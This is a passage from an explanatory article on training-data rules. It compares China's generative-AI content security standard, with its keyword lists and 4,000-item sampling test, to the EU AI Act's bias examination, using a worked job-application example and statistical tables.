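Under the 2024 document, an item fails if it contains any of 31 risks, which range from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to infringing copyright. Nine of them concern discrimination, eight on a named ground (ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health) and the ninth on any other ground. The current standard keeps the list but defines a pass this way only for a model's output. For filtering training data, it refers mainly to 29 of the risks, leaving out two that concern inaccurate or unhelpful content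 in specialised services. Discriminatory content fails whether the test uses all 31 risks or only those 29.

A post that calls everyone from a certain province a thief would therefore fail, but a dataset could still pass if a filter had removed everything written by people from that province.

*China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, a Bit Wise explainer based on a 2024 draft, describes political content as the standard's main concern. Developers need a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each of the eight risks in the political category and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The political category also covers violence, pornography and false information. A companion standard deals specifically with pretraining and fine-tuning data. CSET translated a draft of it as *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*,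 and the translators' introduction explains that the standard's idea of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. The rules are thus partly meant to produce a bias against some political views.

Long keyword lists can also remove harmless text about minorities, as C4's word list did. The State Administration for Market Regulation guards against a similar problem in a model's answers by requiring developers to ask the model at least 300 questions that it should answer. The questions come from a collection that covers subjects such as ethnicity, gender and health, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. The tests of training data, however, set no limit on how much harmless material the filters remove.

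The standard is formally a recommendation, but Bit Wise expects it to be binding in practice because developers need official approval. Developers usually run the tests themselves, and some may hide data that breaks the rules. But regulators also test models before release, and often require higher scores than the standard sets.

### What such a sample can show

A pass rate of 96% allows 160 failures among 4,000 items. If reviewers find exactly 160, the true share of bad items in the dataset is probably between 3.4% and 4.6%. The next table shows how likely a dataset is to pass, assuming reviewers judge every item correctly.

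| True share of bad items | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 3.0% | over 99.9% |
| 3.5% | 96% |
| 4.0% | 52% |
| 4.5% | 7% |
| 5.0% | 0.2% |

The test is therefore good at telling a dataset with 3% bad items from one with 5%, and it works as well for a billion items as for a million. But a dataset as big as Olmo 3's final set of 3.15 billion web documents could still pass with 126 million bad items.

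Disagreement between reviewers may matter more than chance. The two students who judged filtered sentences for Stranisci and colleagues disagreed on 15% of them, although the sample contained many difficult cases. If a developer uses the same keywords to filter the data and to run the software test, the test will find few failures even if the keywords miss a lot of bad material.

A sample of 4,000 is also large enough to reveal many biases in proportions, if someone counts. In the earlier example, 2,000 documents were enough to reveal the dialect's loss. But the standard doesn't require reviewers to keep such a count.

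Counting would not help with very small groups. Deas and colleagues' figures for African American English in C4 imply that a sample of 4,000 documents would contain four or five in that dialect without the word-list filter and about three with it, so chance could easily hide the difference. The sample also contains none of the documents that the filter removed.

### What an examination for bias needs

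Reading the finished dataset will rarely be enough for an examination under Article 10. Suppose a company uses 50,000 past job applications, 5,000 of them from disabled people, to train a system that screens applicants. To tidy the data, it deletes every application with a gap of more than a year in the work history. Illness often causes such gaps, so the rule removes 40% of disabled people's applications and 10% of the others.

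| | Before cleaning | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled applicants | 5,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Other applicants | 45,000 | 4,500 | 40,500 |
| Disabled applicants' share | 10% | 31% | 6.9% |

A reviewer who reads the remaining applications will find them complete and plausible. The company needs group labels, which in this case are health data, to discover that only 6.9% came from disabled people. It also needs a reference population to judge whether 6.9% is too low. If disabled people make up 15% of those likely to apply for such jobs, their share of the data is about 8 percentage points too low.

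The company can use the discarded applications to find out where the shortfall arose. About 3 of the 8 points came from the cleaning rule, which the company can drop. The other 5 existed before cleaning, perhaps because fewer disabled people applied in the past, and the company could make up for those only by collecting more data or giving disabled people's applications extra weight. Without the discarded data, it might spend money collecting new applications and then delete many of them under the same rule.

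The choice of reference population can be contentious. Article 10 refers to the people on whom the provider intends to use the system, which could mean everyone who applies or only those qualified to apply. The engineers in Boyd's experiment disagreed over a similar choice.

Web text is harder to examine because most pages don't identify their authors, and software that tries to identify them is often wrong. Article 4a allows developers to use sensitive data, but they still need a source for the labels.

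### Cost and privacy

Both sets of rules have met objections about the burden they impose. The European Union postponed the high-risk duties partly because technical standards were late and compliance was proving more burdensome than expected. Bit Wise reports that the Chinese technology company Alibaba has argued for lighter control of training data and more restrictions on model outputs.

But an examination for bias doesn't have to cover every item. If the company in the example labelled 200 discarded applications and 200 kept ones, it would expect about 62 of the discarded ones and 14 of the kept ones to be from disabled people. That difference would be strong evidence of bias, from a tenth of the sample that the Chinese standard requires. Labelling an application may take more work than reading it, because the company might have to contact the applicant. The company would also need larger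 samples to detect smaller biases or bias against smaller groups.

A company that checked a screening system's outputs instead of its training data would still need labels showing which applicants are disabled. Each rejection may look reasonable, so the company could discover that the system rejects disabled people more often only by comparing rejection rates between groups.

Privacy is a harder objection to answer, since protecting a group from bias may involve collecting the same information that others could use to discriminate against it. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities asked for robust safeguards and a clearly limited scope for the wider permission, according to the National Law Review. They also warned that simplifying the AI Act must not weaken the protection of personal data, Mondaq reports. The final law keeps the test of strict necessity and the six conditions,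 but it extends the permission to providers and users of any AI system or model. How well it protects privacy will therefore depend largely on how strictly regulators interpret "necessary".

Using small samples reduces the risk, and so does recording how many items a filter removed from each group and then deleting the labels. These counts would also help outside auditors, who may be unable to repeat the analysis because of the ban on sharing the sensitive data with other parties.

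Sometimes a developer doesn't need sensitive data about individuals. Gururangan and colleagues found the bias in the copy of GPT-3's filter by matching school addresses with census figures. Where such a comparison is enough, the first condition in Article 4a rules out using sensitive data. Matching addresses with census figures would not be enough for the job applications, because an address reveals little about whether an applicant is disabled.
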